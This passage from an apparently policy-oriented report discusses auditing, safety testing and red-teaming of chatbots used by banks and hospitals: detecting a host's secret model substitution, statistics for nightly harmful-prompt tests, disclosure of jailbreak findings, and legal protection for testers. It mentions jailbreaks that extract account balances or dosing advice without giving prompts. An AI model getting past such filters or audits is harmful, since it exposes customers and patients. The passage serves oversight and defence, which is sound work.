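A dishonest host is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a company hosting an openly available model might secretly substitute a cheaper, compressed copy, and that it can recognise the unusual queries used by some earlier tests and treat them differently. A bank that suspects its host of cheating should make its checks resemble real customers' messages.

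These methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change made the chatbot easier to attack. After an alert, the deployer should repeat its static test and retry the attacks that succeeded in the past. Until it has the results, the bank could stop the chatbot from making transfers but let it keep answering questions about card fees.

Nightly safety tests measure worse behaviour directly, but small ones are slow to detect it. Suppose the hospital sends 200 harmful prompts every night, its filter normally misses 4% of them, and it investigates if misses double from eight to 16. If the miss rate rises to 6% and results vary independently, the hospital has only about a 15% chance of an alert on any given night, and about a one in three chance of no alert all week. Adding up the week's results works better, because an alert at 75 misses in 1,400 prompts would catch the same rise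 about 86% of the time, with a false alarm only once every two or three years.

### Who should see the results

If one bank finds a way to make a popular assistant reveal account balances, the vendor and every other bank using that assistant need to know. But a detailed public report would also tell fraudsters, and retraining the filter may not remove the weakness completely. Deciding who should see the results therefore also means deciding which details to share and when.

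| Form of disclosure | Who learns from it | What it could safely contain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | The regulator | Full results and unfixed weaknesses | Other firms learn nothing unless the regulator passes on a warning |
| Public summary | Customers, researchers and other firms | Harms tested, attack budget, success rates, false blocks and dates | Firms may choose tests that make them look good |
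| Shared incident report | Firms with similar systems, and their vendors | Product affected, general route of attack and available fix | Firms may fear lawsuits or leaks |

Confidential filing is appropriate for the full test evidence, but a regulator doesn't need a copy of every working jailbreak, and a central collection of them would attract thieves. Examiners could read the most sensitive transcripts on the bank's premises and keep only a description.

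Confidentiality also has legal limits. The *Device Master Files* page explains that the FDA may have to release information under the Freedom of Information Act unless it is a trade secret, confidential commercial information or otherwise legally protected. For devices with premarket approval, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. A summary for a chatbot could include its attack success rates and attack budget but no prompts. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the public would probably learn about a bank's tests only if the bank published its own summary.

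Other deployers would benefit most from shared incident reports. Banks and hospitals already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through industry bodies, which could also share warnings about attacks on chatbots. Reports should include attacks that testers found before any harm occurred, so that other firms can act before a theft. The vendor should hear first so that it can prepare a fix, but other firms may need a brief warning immediately if they can protect themselves by switching off a function.

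Existing reporting duties would not cover many safety filter failures. A 2021 rule requires banks to tell their federal regulator within 36 hours about computer security incidents serious enough to disrupt their operations or threaten financial stability. An AI assistant's disclosure of a few account balances would rarely be that serious. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but they do not have to report a jailbreak merely because a tester used it to get dangerous dosing advice.

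### Protecting people who test in good faith

A tester hired by the hospital needs written permission from everyone whose system the test will affect. The hospital can authorise attacks on its own portal, but the terms of use of the filter vendor, model developer or cloud host may forbid them. The developer's automatic controls might also suspend the hospital's account during the test. The hospital should settle both issues when it signs its contracts, because it will have less bargaining power later.

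Outside researchers have weaker protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing or states from prosecuting. It also concerns research into security flaws, and it is unclear whether persuading a chatbot to give medical advice counts as such research.

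A regulator could ask deployers to publicly promise not to take legal action against testers who use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown a problem and report it privately. The promise would protect testers much more if vendors also made it. Makers of devices covered by the FDA's cybersecurity law must already have a plan for handling weaknesses that includes coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maker agree on when to publish. Congress would probably have to act to protect testers from all civil claims.

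### What regulators could do now

Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas about design and premarket review fit its existing processes, but that some of the postmarket controls may need new legal authority. On that view, the FDA could already ask the maker of a chatbot it reviews for an attack test, the test's budget and a plan for detecting changes to the foundation model. It could also decide to review symptom checkers that it currently leaves alone, if they meet the definition of a device.

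The FDA would probably need a new law to require filings from model developers or to regulate chatbots that aren't devices. Another agency may be better placed to make hospitals retest after they change a setting. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, for example, sets conditions that hospitals must meet to receive Medicare payments.

Bank supervisors may have more power over testing than SR 26-2 suggests. Their long-standing information security guidelines call for banks to test key controls regularly and have independent people conduct or review the tests. The guidelines don't mention chatbots, but a filter that stops a chatbot from revealing one customer's balance to another could easily be described as a key control. The agencies could say so, which would give examiners a firmer basis than guidance on models. The Bank Service Company Act also lets the agencies examine some services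 that outside companies perform for banks. Whether it covers a particular filter or foundation model depends on what the supplier does for the bank.

The agencies might not need an act of Congress to specifically require yearly attack tests, because they can already set operating standards for banks. Their unwillingness is a more likely obstacle, since the OCC and the FDIC have just limited examiners' formal criticism and a new testing duty would tighten supervision.

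Legal power is of little use if nobody at the agency can tell a hard test from an easy one. An examiner who knows credit models well may not notice that all 3,000 prompts in a file are versions of the same attack. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Agencies could share a small team of specialists, perhaps with help from NIST, whose staff have published on both attacks and test statistics. They could also check their reviewers by giving them invented evidence files with known flaws and counting how many flaws the reviewers find.
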